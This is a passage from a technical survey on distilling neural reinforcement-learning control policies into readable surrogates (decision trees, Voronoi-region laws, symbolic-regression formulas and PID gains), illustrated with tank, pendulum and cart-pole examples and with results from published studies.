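| Hopper | 89% (720) | 17% (4,238) | 86% (850) |
| Half-cheetah | 78% (3,215) | 47% (6,032) | 85% (7,500) |

The double pendulum shows the benefit of linear leaves most clearly. Small errors in the force soon topple it, and the plain tree, with its stepped output, achieved almost no return. On the swimmer and the half-cheetah, Cubist had the higher return but needed a much larger model.

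The sizes are less conclusive than they look, because the measure inflates the size of plain trees. It adds up the tests on the path to every leaf, counting shared tests repeatedly, and adds one for every measurement at every leaf. A mountain-car tree with seven tests and eight leaves gets a size of 40. By the author's calculation from this definition, the half-cheetah tree has fewer than 355 leaves, and writing it out once would take at most about 2,800 numbers, fewer than ORCAID's 3,215. The small number of leaves may also help explain why the half-cheetah tree kept only 47% of the return while VIPER's tree, with 4,879 leaves, kept 96%, although the two trees imitated different networks.

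Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had six language models score the surrogates' readability from 1 to 5. ORCAID scored higher than the plain trees on seven of the nine tasks but slightly lower on the hopper and the half-cheetah, where its surrogates were largest. No people took part, so it is unknown whether a plant operator would agree with the scores.

The rules had one practical use that didn't depend on the scores, which was to reveal states where the neural policy had not learned the swimmer's symmetry. A rule for one side of its symmetrical body should also work when mirrored. When Lopez-Miguel and colleagues overrode the policy with mirrored rules, some raised its return by up to 4.2%.

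### Nearest-point regions instead of splits

States can also be divided up without tests. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) places reference points among the states and gives each point a linear law. The controller applies the law of the point nearest to the current state. The region of states nearest to a given point is called a Voronoi cell.

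The method starts with one reference point and one control law for all the data. After each round of fitting, it takes the states far from their reference point and uses the critic, the Q-function learned during the neural policy's training, to estimate the value of the surrogate's action in each. It then clusters the states with the lowest values and places new reference points at the cluster centres.

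| Task | Network's return | Critic-driven: return (laws) | Random placement: return (laws) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple navigation | 15.2 | 13.5 (3.6) | 13.4 (6.4) |
| Mountain car | 93.7 | 90.8 (5.8) | 91.9 (14.4) |
| Lunar lander | 161.8 | 154.8 (55.9) | 160.8 (152.0) |
| Two-legged walker | 313.0 | 226.0 (116.7) | 195.1 (363.8) |

These averages over 20 runs show that using the critic mainly reduces the number of laws needed. Random placement needed about two to three times as many, but it did slightly better on the mountain car and the lunar lander. On the walker, even a surrogate with 117 laws lost more than a quarter of the network's return.

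The choice of states has a weakness, because a low value doesn't always mean that the surrogate chose badly. When the tank is about to overflow, the value is low whatever the valve does, so the method may add laws there even if the surrogate already matches the policy. The loss $V(s) - Q(s,a)$ from the previous section would avoid this because it measures only the value lost by taking the surrogate's action.

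The laws can be easy to read. One mountain-car run produced three. The law for the far side of the valley was a constant push of 1.000 to the right, and the law for the valley floor was $-1.846x + 39.945v - 1.567$, where $x$ is the position and $v$ the velocity. For a car at rest at $x = -0.573$, this gives a force of about −0.51, a push to the left to gain a run-up. Knowing which law applies is harder. Deproost and colleagues concede that the boundaries may be too complex to give any insight. For the walker, an operator would have to compare distances to over a hundred points, each defined by 24 measurements.

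### Soft trees

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts every weight a little in the direction that improves the result. This doesn't work for an ordinary tree, because a small change in a threshold usually changes no action at all, and then suddenly changes one completely. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, get around this with soft, or differentiable, trees. A soft test takes both branches at once and gives the "yes" branch the weight

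$$\mu(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(\beta\cdot s-\varphi)}}$$

where $\beta \cdot s$ is a weighted sum of the measurements, $\varphi$ is the threshold and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the test switches. If the tank's rule is 70% above an error of 5 cm and 50% below it, with $\alpha = 1$, an error of 6 cm gives the "yes" branch a weight of 0.73 and the valve an opening of 64.6%. The output changes smoothly, but every leaf contributes to it, so following one path no longer explains the action.

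Silva and colleagues therefore convert the soft tree into a hard one after training. In each test, they keep only the measurement with the largest weight and rescale the threshold to match, and in each leaf they keep only the preferred action. This can discard what the training found. In the pump example, the ideal soft test gives both measurements equal weight if they are scaled to the same range, so keeping only one sets the pump wrongly on a quarter of the graph. Vos and Verwer also report that the hard tree can perform much worse than the soft one. Engineers who use this method should measure the return after the conversion.

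The same training can produce a rule list, a tree in which every "yes" leads straight to an action. The tank's tree in the table of four forms is an example: 70% if the error is above 5 cm, otherwise 30% if it is below −5 cm, otherwise 50%. A rule list reads from top to bottom like an operating procedure, but a long one can be slow to use because reaching the last rule requires checking all the others first.

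### Depth limits and pruning

The simplest way to keep a tree small is to limit its depth. A tree with three levels of tests has at most eight leaves. But the limit cuts every branch at the same level, whether or not further tests would matter. Pruning instead starts from a large tree and removes parts of it.

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) distilled ten neural policies into trees of up to 1,024 leaves and pruned them in three ways. They lowered the depth limit step by step, replaced nodes whose rows nearly all had the same action, or removed the nodes that the running controller visited least. After each step, they also merged pairs of leaves with the same action, which simplifies the tree without changing its behaviour.

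The visit-based method gave the best results on most tasks. It removes a batch of rarely visited nodes, runs the smaller tree, and keeps the change only if the return stays high enough. Otherwise it halves the batch and tries again. If $R_0$ is the original tree's return and $R_{i-1}$ the return after the last accepted step, the next tree must reach

$$\min\big(\max(R_{i-1}-\Delta,\ \Phi),\ R_0-\Delta\big)$$

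where $\Delta$ is the loss allowed in one step and $\Phi$ is a floor for the whole process. With $R_0 = 200$, $\Delta = 10$ and $\Phi = 140$, a tree that has slipped to 185 may slip to 175 next. The outer minimum prevents a lucky 230 from raising the bar to 220; the next tree needs only 190.

On a lunar lander with continuous thrust, the neural policy scored 262 and the 1,024-leaf tree scored 236.5. Pruning to 126 leaves lowered the score to 163.5, but the 32-leaf tree scored 206.4. Ringer and Tokic suggest overfitting as a reason why scores can rise with further pruning. Some of the difference may also be chance, because the standard deviations across runs were between 91 and 164. Anyone who picks the best tree from a long series of pruning steps should test it again on new runs.

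Pruning by visit count is also risky when the controller runs a plant. The branch that handles a blocked outlet may get no visits in a month of normal operation, and checking the return won't reveal that the branch was removed unless the test runs include a blocked outlet. An engineer can add such runs or exempt branches like this one from pruning.

### How large the tree must be, and how large people can read

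The table shows results for trees with a fixed action in each leaf. The first three rows give the best result from six runs with either VIPER or the direct method described below, on versions of the tasks with only two possible actions.

| Task | Leaves | Return | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 4 | near-optimal | Vos and Verwer |
| Pendulum | 16 | near-optimal | Vos and Verwer |
| Cart-pole, starting with the pole hanging down | 64 to 128 | near-optimal | Vos and Verwer |
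| Lunar lander, continuous thrust | 32 | 78% of network's | Ringer and Tokic |
| Lunar lander, continuous thrust | 1,024 | 90% of network's | Ringer and Tokic |
| Two-legged walker | up to 1,024 | 46% of network's | Ringer and Tokic |
| Half-cheetah | up to 1,024 | 56% of network's | Ringer and Tokic |
| Half-cheetah | 4,879 | 96% of network's | Bastani and colleagues |

Trees seem to become hard to read near the low end of this range. Vos and Verwer show a 29-node tree for the hanging cart-pole and say that it may be too large to interpret completely, though they could explain parts of it. When the cart is far to the left, the tree moves it back to the right unless the pole is falling to the left, and the branch for the far right is a mirror image. Roth, Topin and colleagues (2019), in *Conservative Q-Improvement*, cite 1980s work in which chess experts struggled to understand a program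 whose explanations took the form of a complex decision tree.

None of these papers tested how many leaves a person can follow. Ringer and Tokic point out that a larger tree with meaningful measurements may be easier to read than a smaller one without them. A few dozen leaves is probably the most an engineer can grasp as a whole. On this evidence, a tree of that size is enough for tasks with few measurements and on-off actions, but not for the walking robots. A control loop with three or four measurements and one valve is closer to the simpler tasks, particularly if the tree has engineered inputs or linear leaves.

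### Optimising the tree directly

Reinforcement learning can also train a decision tree directly, without a neural policy to imitate. Vos and Verwer's Decision Tree Policy Optimization (DTPO) starts with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability. In each round, the tree controls the process for 10,000 steps, and a separate neural network estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. DTPO then raises the probabilities of the better actions, lowers those of the worse ones, and fits a new regression tree to the adjusted probabilities. DTPO keeps the new tree only if the tree improves the training objective. At the end, each leaf keeps only its most probable action, and the finished controller doesn't use the neural network.

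Vos and Verwer compared DTPO with VIPER on 17 tasks, using trees with at most 16 leaves and three runs per task. VIPER had the higher average return on ten tasks and DTPO on seven, though some differences were smaller than the uncertainty.

| Task | VIPER's teacher | VIPER tree | DTPO tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −153.8 | −207.5 | −628.5 |
| Maze with slippery ice (8 × 8) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
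| 3D navigation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 49.30 |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 0.19 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Noughts and crosses | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.86 |

VIPER usually did better when its teacher had learned the task well. It failed in 3D navigation and the tiger game because its teacher, a network trained by Q-learning, had not learned them well. A network trained by another method scored 53.2 and 1.00 on these two tasks, and distilling that one might have worked. Noughts and crosses is better evidence for direct training because the teacher was nearly perfect. A 16-leaf tree still could not reproduce its play, while DTPO found a strategy that suited a small tree. With 128 leaves, the two methods performed about equally well overall.

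Conservative Q-Improvement, from Roth and colleagues, also trains a tree directly. It begins with one leaf and keeps estimating how much each possible split would add to the expected return, weighted by how often the controller visits that leaf. It splits a leaf only when this weighted gain exceeds a threshold, which falls slowly until a split occurs and then resets to its starting value.

In a simulated robot-navigation task, the method produced trees of about 20 nodes with an average reward of −18.6. An earlier direct method, which splits a leaf when its Q-values appear to come from two different distributions, produced 194 nodes and an average reward of −75.7. Tuning the new method for size instead of reward reduced its trees to seven nodes and lowered the average reward to −27.2, mostly because one of the ten runs failed. Roth and colleagues did not compare their method with distillation,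 so the result shows only that splitting to improve return works better than splitting to make Q-values accurate. The method cannot undo a split, whereas DTPO fits a new tree in every round.

These two direct methods were tested only with discrete actions, so the results provide no evidence about valves that can take any position. Direct training can also require more simulated steps if a good neural policy already exists. DTPO used about 15 million steps per task, while VIPER needed roughly 4.7 million on top of the 10 million that trained its teacher. A directly trained tree is a replacement surrogate only in the loosest sense, since it doesn't imitate another policy. It may run the plant well, but operators cannot use it to understand what a neural policy is doing.

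## Fitting formulas by symbolic regression

A tree with constant leaves makes the valve jump from one opening to another. A formula such as $u = 50 + 2e + 0.002e^3$ moves the valve smoothly and fits on one line. Ordinary regression can find the three numbers in this formula, but only after an engineer has decided to include a cubic term. Symbolic regression searches for the terms and the numbers together.

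### How the search works

The software stores each formula as an expression tree, which is different from a decision tree. The leaves of an expression tree are measurements and constants, and every other node is an operation on the branches below it. In the tree for $50 + 2e$, a plus sign at the top joins the constant 50 to the product of 2 and $e$.

The usual search method is genetic programming, which improves a population of formulas over many generations. Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017), in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, describe a typical procedure:

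1. Generate a population of random formulas, for example 1,000, and score each one.
2. Choose parents by tournament, which means drawing three formulas at random and keeping the best.
3. Cross two parents by cutting a branch from each and swapping the branches.
4. Mutate the best formulas by changing their constants slightly, typically by about 10%, and keep the changes that improve the score.
5. Simplify some of the formulas, for example by replacing $2 + 3$ with 5.
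6. Fill 30% of the new generation with fresh random formulas, so that the population stays varied, and repeat from step 2.

Suppose the parents in step 3 are $50 + 2e$ and $1.1 \times (50 + 0.5q)$, where $q$ is the extra inflow to the tank. Swapping the 50 in the first with the bracket in the second produces $50 + 0.5q + 2e$, a sensible linear law, and $1.1 \times 50$, which holds the valve at 55% regardless of the inputs. This constant formula scores badly and soon drops out.

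Without a limit on size, the formulas would grow until they fitted every quirk of the data. Hein and colleagues cap a formula's size at 100, counting 1 for each measurement, constant, addition, subtraction or multiplication, 2 for a division, 4 for an absolute value and 5 for an if-then choice. On this scale, a small neural policy for the cart-pole, with two layers of ten neurons, has a size of 2,471. An engineer can raise the weight of any operation that plant staff find hard to read.

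### Choosing a formula from the front

The search returns the best formula it has found at each size. These formulas make up a Pareto front, on which a lower error always requires a larger formula. The table shows part of such a front for the tank. The author calculated it for a neural policy that follows the cubic formula above exactly, with level errors spread evenly between −15 and 15 cm. The last column gives the root-mean-square error in percentage points of valve opening.

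| Size | Formula | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50$ | 19.7 |
| 3 | $50 + e$ | 11.0 |
| 5 | $50 + 2.27e$ | 1.0 |
| 11 | $50 + e\,(2 + 0.002\,e\,e)$ | 0 |

Most engineers would look for the size beyond which further terms add too little accuracy to justify the complexity, which here is size 5. However, the average error doesn't show where this formula is inaccurate. At 15 cm above the setpoint, where an overflow is closest, it opens the valve 2.7 points less than the neural policy does.

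The engineer should therefore run several formulas from the front in closed loop and compare their returns. Repeating the whole search also helps, because a term that recurs is more likely to reflect the process than one that appears once. In ten separate searches on the cart-pole, Hein and colleagues found that formulas up to size 15 used the same measurements in nearly the same proportions. Finally, the engineer should check for places where a formula could go wrong, such as division by a quantity that can reach zero.

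### Regression and tuning on the pendulum

Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, examined how such formulas behave in closed loop. Their simplest task was a simulated pendulum with a motor at the pivot. The motor is too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so the controller has to swing it up and then hold it upright. With $\theta$ for the angle from upright, $\omega$ for the angular velocity and $a$ for the torque, the reward at each step is

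$$r = -\theta^2 - 0.1\,\omega^2 - 0.001\,a^2$$

A run lasts 200 steps of 0.05 seconds. A pendulum that simply hung still would score about −1,974, by the author's arithmetic.

Cyranka and colleagues trained a neural policy that achieved a mean return of −149. They then ran symbolic regression on a sample of the states it had visited during training, allowing only basic arithmetic. The resulting formula scored −1,061. In *S-REINFORCE*, Dutta, Wang and colleagues (2023) call the underlying problem an objective mismatch, because the regression minimises the error in the actions while the engineer wants a high return. Their method fits formulas at intervals while the network is still learning, and uses them to select some of the actions.

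Cyranka and colleagues dealt with the mismatch by keeping the structure of the formula and tuning its constants for return. An evolutionary search over the constants raised the mean return to −165, and gradient descent through the simulator produced another formula with −207. After some tidying, the formula that scored −165 is

$$a = -(8.39\sin\theta + 2.09\,\omega)\cos\theta + 0.24\sin\theta$$

An engineer can interpret this formula. Near the top, $\cos\theta$ is close to 1, so the torque opposes both the tilt and the motion, much like the proportional and derivative terms of a PID controller. Near the bottom, $\cos\theta$ is close to −1, which reverses the velocity term, so the motor pushes in the direction of motion and the swings grow.

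Tuning a formula's constants to increase return is suitable when the surrogate will replace the neural policy, but less suitable when it is meant to explain that policy, because the constants are no longer fitted to the policy's actions.

### A small change in the simulator

A simulator advances in small time steps, and there is more than one way to calculate a step. The training simulator updated the velocity first and used the new value to update the angle, which is the semi-implicit Euler scheme. The explicit Euler scheme uses the old velocity instead. With a step of length $h$, the two rules for the angle are

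$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + h\,\omega_{k+1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + h\,\omega_k$$

Both schemes approximate the same pendulum. By the author's calculation, the angles they give after one step of 0.05 seconds differ by at most 3 degrees. Cyranka and colleagues ran the controllers under both schemes without retraining them. The controllers included a ten-neuron network distilled from the large one and a formula that Landajuela and colleagues published in 2021.

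| Controller | Semi-implicit, 0.05 s (training) | Explicit, 0.05 s | Semi-implicit, 0.025 s | Explicit, 0.025 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, evolutionary tuning | −165 | −659 | −331 | −1,020 |
| Formula, gradient tuning | −207 | −604 | −431 | −910 |
| Landajuela formula | −150 | −703 | −318 | −994 |
| Ten-neuron network | −157 | −304 | −311 | −290 |
| Neural policy | −149 | −138 | −298 | −278 |

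Halving the step roughly doubles the normal score, evidently because a run then takes twice as many steps. After adjustment for this, the neural policy's scores were about equally good in all four simulators. The formulas scored much worse under the explicit scheme, including the Landajuela formula, which had nearly matched the neural policy in training. A real pendulum follows neither scheme exactly, so a controller that works under only one of them may fail on hardware.

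### Orbits that never settle

The low averages came from runs in which the pendulum never came to rest. To find such runs, Cyranka and colleagues searched for the starting states with the worst scores, then looked nearby for a periodic orbit (a motion that repeats exactly) that stays away from the upright position.

A computer simulation alone can't prove that an orbit exists, because rounding errors might create a false one. The proof starts by writing the orbit as a list $X$ of states, each of which must follow from the one before, with the last leading back to the first, give or take whole turns. The mismatches in this list form a function $G(X)$, which is zero only for a true orbit. For a numerical candidate $\bar X$ and a matrix $A$ that roughly inverts the derivative $DG(\bar X)$, the computer finds bounds

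$$\|A\,G(\bar X)\| \le Y, \qquad \|I - A\,DG(\bar X)\| \le Z_0, \qquad \|A\,(DG(\bar X+\delta) - DG(\bar X))\| \le Z_2$$

where the last bound holds for every $\delta$ of size up to $r^*$. If $Z_0 + Z_2 < 1$ and $Y/(1 - Z_0 - Z_2) \le r^*$, exactly one true orbit lies within $r^*$ of the candidate. The reason is that the correction $X - A\,G(X)$ then brings any two nearby candidates closer together, so repeating it leads to a single solution. The software calculates with intervals that are certain to contain the exact numbers, which rules out rounding as an explanation.

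For the Landajuela formula, the proofs show the pendulum spinning round and round under both schemes, at steps from 0.01 down to 0.001 seconds. The author calculated from the step counts that, with a step of 0.01 seconds, one turn takes 1.66 seconds under the explicit scheme and 2.02 under the semi-implicit one. With a step of 0.001 seconds, the times are 1.84 and 1.87 seconds. Smaller steps bring a simulation closer to a physical pendulum, and the two periods converge as the step shrinks, so the spinning is probably a real property of this formula that the coarse training simulator suppressed. The gradient-tuned formula has a proven orbit even in the simulator used to tune it.

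This is easy to miss in a mean return. The formula with a return of −165 scores 16 points below the neural policy. Every run may have been slightly worse, or 98% may have been just as good while 2% lost about 800 points each. Cyranka and colleagues averaged over 100 random starts, so 2% would be two runs. The length of a run also limits how much return it can lose. On its proven orbit, the gradient-tuned formula loses at least 0.18 points per step. This guarantees a loss of only 36 points in a 200-step test, but the loss continues for as long as the controller runs.

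Reading the formula reveals some faults but not others. For a size-9 formula in the training simulator, the worst run found scored −9,869.6 over 1,000 steps, the same as a pendulum hanging motionless would score. Both tuned formulas give zero torque in that position because every term contains $\sin\theta$ or $\omega$. An engineer could quickly spot this and add a small push. The formulas show no such obvious sign of the spinning orbits, so finding those takes a search over starting states.

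The problem also appeared in a cart-pole task that starts with the pole hanging down. Changing the scheme there lowered the mean return of a formula of complexity 21 from 334 to 220, while the neural policy's stayed at about 382. In one bad run, the formula kept the pole almost perfectly upright while the cart moved away faster and faster. The reward depended only on the pole's angle, so the runaway cart did not lower the return until it left the track and ended the run.

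Cyranka and colleagues suggest that robustness grows with the number of parameters. Their ten-neuron network usually fell between the formulas and the neural policy, which fits this pattern. But two tasks and a handful of formulas are weak evidence for a general rule, and the large networks had faults too. The neural policy for the cart-pole also has proven orbits, mostly small oscillations, and it had at least one disastrous run when the step was halved. These results are a good reason to test a formula under several schemes and step sizes and to search for its worst starting states. Tuning the constants on several simulators at once might also help, although the pendulum study did not try it.

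### Formulas for a walking robot

Acero and Li (2024), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion*, applied symbolic regression to a much harder problem. They trained neural policies for four gaits of a simulated four-legged robot, using about 205 hours of simulated time per gait, and distilled each policy from ten minutes of data. They collected the data with a form of DAgger in which the neural policy took every action at first and only every eighth action by the end.

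The three kinds of surrogate were a gradient boosting machine, an explainable boosting machine, and a formula with a complexity limit of 90. A gradient boosting machine adds up many shallow decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. An explainable boosting machine adds up one learned curve per measurement, plus some tables for pairs of measurements, so a reader can plot each part separately.

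On held-out data, the gradient boosting machines explained 95% to 99% of the variance in the neural policy's actions, and the formulas explained 66% to 73%. The gap was wider in closed loop. Running alone, the gradient boosting machines earned more reward than the neural policy in all four gaits, by over 10% in walking and by 2% to 7% in the others. The formulas could not keep the robot going for more than a couple of gait cycles.

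However, the formulas did well when the neural policy took every second action, and in two gaits the mixture beat the neural policy alone by 10 to 12%. The robot's previous action was among the most important inputs to the boosted models. If the formulas relied on it too, that may explain the difference, because a formula running alone receives its own errors back as input, while one alternating with the neural policy regularly receives a good action.

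A formula of this size might still be able to make the robot walk. Acero and Li ran each regression for only 20 iterations and report no tuning for return, the step that made the pendulum formulas work. The boosted models worked, but they use a sum of many trees for every joint, which an operator could hardly read as a rule.

### Replacing the search with a trained network

Symbolic regression is slow because it searches through possible formulas, and their number grows exponentially with their length. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (Wang, Bulitko and colleagues, 2026) avoids this search by training a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to write the formula directly. The researchers generated 450,100 random formulas, calculated the actions each one produced on random inputs, and trained the transformer to recover the formula from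 64 examples of inputs and actions.

They tested it on 243 neural policies that controlled simulated creatures looking for grass. Each policy had 11 inputs and five possible actions. The transformer produced a formula in 0.63 seconds on average, and its formulas matched the policies' actions more often than those from a 45-minute genetic search. One formula moved the creature left, up or right, whichever had the most grass, unless the creature's age exceeded all three grass values, in which case it moved down. This formula chose the same action as the neural policy on 509 of 512 test inputs.

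This speed would let an engineer refit a surrogate for each new version of the neural policy. But Wang and colleagues measured agreement on random inputs, not on the states the creatures encountered, and they did not test whether a formula could keep a creature alive. Their formulas also used only the constants 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, which is too coarse for most valves. Training the transformer took about 28 hours, and a plant with different measurements would need a new one.

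### Searching on a plant model without a teacher

Genetic programming can also score formulas by their return, with no neural policy to imitate. In a method proposed in 2017, Hein and colleagues train neural networks on recorded plant data to predict how the plant will respond to an action. They run every candidate formula on this model from a fixed set of starting states and use the average return as its score, so the formula never has to control the real plant during the search.

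They compared this direct search with symbolic regression on a neural policy trained on the same model. On the mountain car, the two approaches produced formulas of similar quality. On the cart-pole, direct search produced better formulas at almost every size and was more consistent between runs. The hardest test was Siemens' industrial benchmark, an artificial plant with noise, delayed effects and three control variables. Its controller can use the last 30 readings of six quantities. On this benchmark, the formulas fitted to the neural policy failed completely, while directly searched formulas of size 11 or more did better than the neural policy.

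The result favours direct search, but the comparison used the simplest kind of imitation. The regression used only states from the neural policy's own runs, with no DAgger and no tuning for return. Its populations were ten times as large as those for direct search, so a lack of candidates probably doesn't explain why imitation did worse.

Hein and Labisch (2021), in *Trustworthy AI for Process Automation on a Chylla-Haase Polymerization Reactor*, applied direct search to a simulated reactor that turns batches of monomer into polymer. The reactor's temperature is hard to hold because the controller must sometimes heat and sometimes cool. Normally, an operator enters a temperature for a PID controller to maintain. Hein and Labisch kept the PID controller "for safety and acceptance reasons" and searched for a formula that adjusts the setpoint it receives. The formula's inputs are the operator's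 target temperature, the actual temperature, the masses of monomer and polymer, the heat loss and the heat of reaction.

The ordinary logs couldn't be used for this because the setpoint never changed during a batch. Hein and Labisch therefore simulated 100 batches with one random setpoint change in each, trained a model on the results, and ran the search for 100 generations. They report that the new formulas reduced the temperature error by up to 37%. Because the comparison was with a constant setpoint, a control engineer might have achieved part of this reduction by hand. They also tested the formulas in Siemens' simulator rather than on a reactor. The only claim about use on real equipment is in Hein's *Interpretable Control for Industrial Systems by Genetic Programming*, which briefly mentions evaluations on traffic lights and wind turbines, where experts selected promising formulas, but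 gives no figures.

### Eight controllers for the cart-pole

In 2020, Hein and colleagues compared eight methods using the same 10,000 recorded steps from the cart-pole. None of the methods could use experiments on the system itself. The table gives the average penalty (the return with its sign reversed) on a model learned from the data and on the "real" system, which was also a simulator.

| Method | Readable | Learned model | "Real" system |
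|---|---|---|---|
| Linear law from control theory | yes | 2.23 | 3.01 |
| Two PID controllers, tuned by hand | yes | 2.03 | 3.04 |
| Planning each action on the model | no | 1.25 | 4.20 |
| Q-function network | no | 2.71 | 5.4 |
| Neural policy | no | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| Fuzzy rules with tuned numbers | yes | 1.82 | 2.69 |
| Fuzzy rules from genetic programming | yes | 1.81 | 2.80 |
| Formula from genetic programming | yes | 1.88 | 2.71 |

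(Fuzzy rules are if-then rules whose outputs are blended according to how well each rule fits the current state.) Planning had by far the lowest penalty on the model but one of the highest on the real system, because it exploited the model's errors. The formula's performance dropped much less on the real system, where it did slightly better than the neural policy.

This seems to contradict the pendulum study, in which the neural policies coped better with a change of simulator, but the kinds of change were different. A model learned from 10,000 steps contains errors that a flexible controller can exploit and a short formula mostly can't. In the pendulum study, the networks and formulas trained on exact equations, and it was hard to cover every angle and speed with a few terms. Hein and colleagues also compared average penalties and reported no search for bad starting states, so their formulas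 could have rare failures that the table doesn't show.

They also built a physical cart-pole from cheap sensors, recorded about 17,000 steps while a person drove it with a game pad, and searched for a formula using a model of that data. The first formula they tried balanced the pole. It contains the term $\theta_{t-9}/(0.65 + \dot\theta_{t-8})$, where the subscripts count back in time steps. This term becomes very large if the angular velocity eight steps ago was close to −0.65. An engineer could notice this and guard against it before switching the machine on.

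For the simulated cart-pole, one of the best short formulas was

$$F = 6.98\,\theta + 2\,\dot\theta + \rho + 0.94\,\dot\rho$$

where $F$ sets the force on the cart, $\theta$ is the pole's angle, $\rho$ is the cart's position and a dot marks a velocity. Its penalty on the real system was 2.73, almost the same as for the best formulas of any size. The search could have used divisions, absolute values and if-then choices, but this formula is a plain weighted sum of the four measurements. Its ratio of angle to angular velocity is 3.5, close to the 3.8 in the linear law from control theory.

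## Fitting linear feedback laws and PID structures

The short cart-pole formula that Hein and colleagues found is a linear feedback law, a weighted sum of the measurements. An engineer who assumes this form from the start doesn't need a search over formulas. Differentiation or ordinary regression gives the numbers directly, and a variant of the regression gives the gains of a PID controller. (The tank calculations in this section are the author's own.)

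### Two ways to get a linear law

Let $s_0$ be the operating point, the state in which the process comes to rest under the neural policy $\pi$, and let $u_0 = \pi(s_0)$ be the action there. Close to this point, a smooth policy behaves like its tangent:

$$\pi(s) \approx u_0 + K(s - s_0), \qquad K = \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial s}\Big|_{s_0}$$

Each number in $K$ is a derivative, the change in the action per unit change in one measurement. The software that trains neural networks can compute these derivatives automatically. Regression instead fits $u_0$ and $K$ to the policy's actions over logged states.

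The tank policy from the previous section, $u = 50 + 2e + 0.002e^3$, has a slope of 2 at the setpoint. Regression over errors between −15 and 15 cm gives a slope of 2.27, as before.

| Error (cm) | Neural policy | Tangent: $50 + 2e$ | Regression: $50 + 2.27e$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 60.3% | 60% | 61.4% |
| 10 | 72% | 70% | 72.7% |
| 15 | 86.8% | 80% | 84.1% |

The tangent stays within 1 point of the policy up to an error of about 8 cm and then gets worse quickly. The regression law is less accurate near the setpoint but more accurate over the whole range of the data. An engineer has no reason to trust either one beyond that range.

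The tangent's advantage is that it can show whether the neural policy itself is stable near the operating point. If each extra point of valve opening lowers the level by 0.1 cm over the next minute, the law $50 + 2e$ turns an error of $e$ into $e - 0.1 \times 2e = 0.8e$, so a small disturbance shrinks by a fifth every minute. With a slope above 20, each error would be larger than the last and have the opposite sign. For several measurements, the engineer does the same test by checking that the eigenvalues of $A + BK$ have a magnitude below 1, where the matrices $A$ and $B$ describe the process near the operating point. The test doesn't show how far from that point the conclusion holds.

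Differentiating the policy can also give a misleading slope. The policy $50 + 2e + 0.5\sin(10e)$, with the sine in radians, never differs from $50 + 2e$ by more than half a point, but its slope at the setpoint is 7 rather than 2. Trained networks can have small ripples like this, and regression averages them out. If the two methods give very different slopes, the engineer should plot the policy's action against each measurement before using either.

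### Gain schedules

A process that runs at several operating points may need a different law at each. In the tank, the flow through the outlet grows with the square root of the level, so one point of valve opening drains less water when the level is low. A neural policy that responds equally well at every level must therefore use larger slopes at low levels. Differentiating it at three setpoints might give this table:

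| Setpoint | Resting opening | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 100 cm | 71% | 2.8 |
| 150 cm | 58% | 2.3 |
| 200 cm | 50% | 2.0 |

This is a gain schedule, a set of local laws with a rule for choosing between them. The controller looks up the two nearest rows and interpolates. At 125 cm it would use a slope of 2.6, compared with the policy's 2.5. The trees with linear leaves and the nearest-point laws described earlier are also gain schedules, except that software chose the regions.

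Control engineers know gain schedules well, but checking each law separately isn't enough. Lawrence, Stewart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem* that switching between laws makes the closed loop nonlinear and its stability harder to analyse, even if every law is stable by itself. The tests should therefore include runs that move between operating points.

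### PID gains from the last three errors

A PID controller's output depends on the sum of all past errors, including those from before the log began. Regressing the change in output instead avoids this problem. At time step $t$, the output is

$$u_t = u_0 + K_p e_t + K_i \sum_{j \le t} e_j + K_d\,(e_t - e_{t-1})$$

Subtracting the same expression for step $t-1$ removes $u_0$ and all but one term of the sum:

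$$\Delta u_t = K_p(e_t - e_{t-1}) + K_i e_t + K_d(e_t - 2e_{t-1} + e_{t-2})$$

The right-hand side contains only the last three errors, so the engineer can fit

$$\Delta u_t = b_0 e_t + b_1 e_{t-1} + b_2 e_{t-2}$$

by ordinary regression. Matching the coefficients gives $b_0 = K_p + K_i + K_d$, $b_1 = -K_p - 2K_d$ and $b_2 = K_d$. Therefore

$$K_d = b_2, \qquad K_p = -b_1 - 2b_2, \qquad K_i = b_0 + b_1 + b_2$$

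If the regression returns $(1.3, -1.4, 0.2)$, the gains are $K_d = 0.2$, $K_p = 1.4 - 0.4 = 1.0$ and $K_i = 1.3 - 1.4 + 0.2 = 0.1$. An error that jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there provides a check. The output first rises by 1.3, then falls by 0.1 when the derivative term drops out, and then rises by 0.1 at every step as the integral grows.

These gains are per time step. For a controller that acts every $\Delta$ minutes, the gains in the continuous formula are $k_P = K_p$, $k_I = K_i/\Delta$ and $k_D = K_d\,\Delta$. With half-minute steps, the example gives $k_I = 0.2$ and $k_D = 0.1$.

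*Your PID Is Already a Neural Network* (Félix-Arredondo, Astengo-Noguez and Ucan-Puc, 2026) restates the classical result that a discrete PID controller is exactly equivalent to a recurrent network, meaning a network with memory. The network stores two numbers, the running integral and the last error, and its three trainable weights correspond one-to-one to the PID gains. If the neural policy behaves like a PID controller, the regression can recover that controller exactly. But the regression returns three gains for any policy, so the engineer also has to check how much of the policy's behaviour those gains leave unexplained.

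### When the fitted gains are wrong

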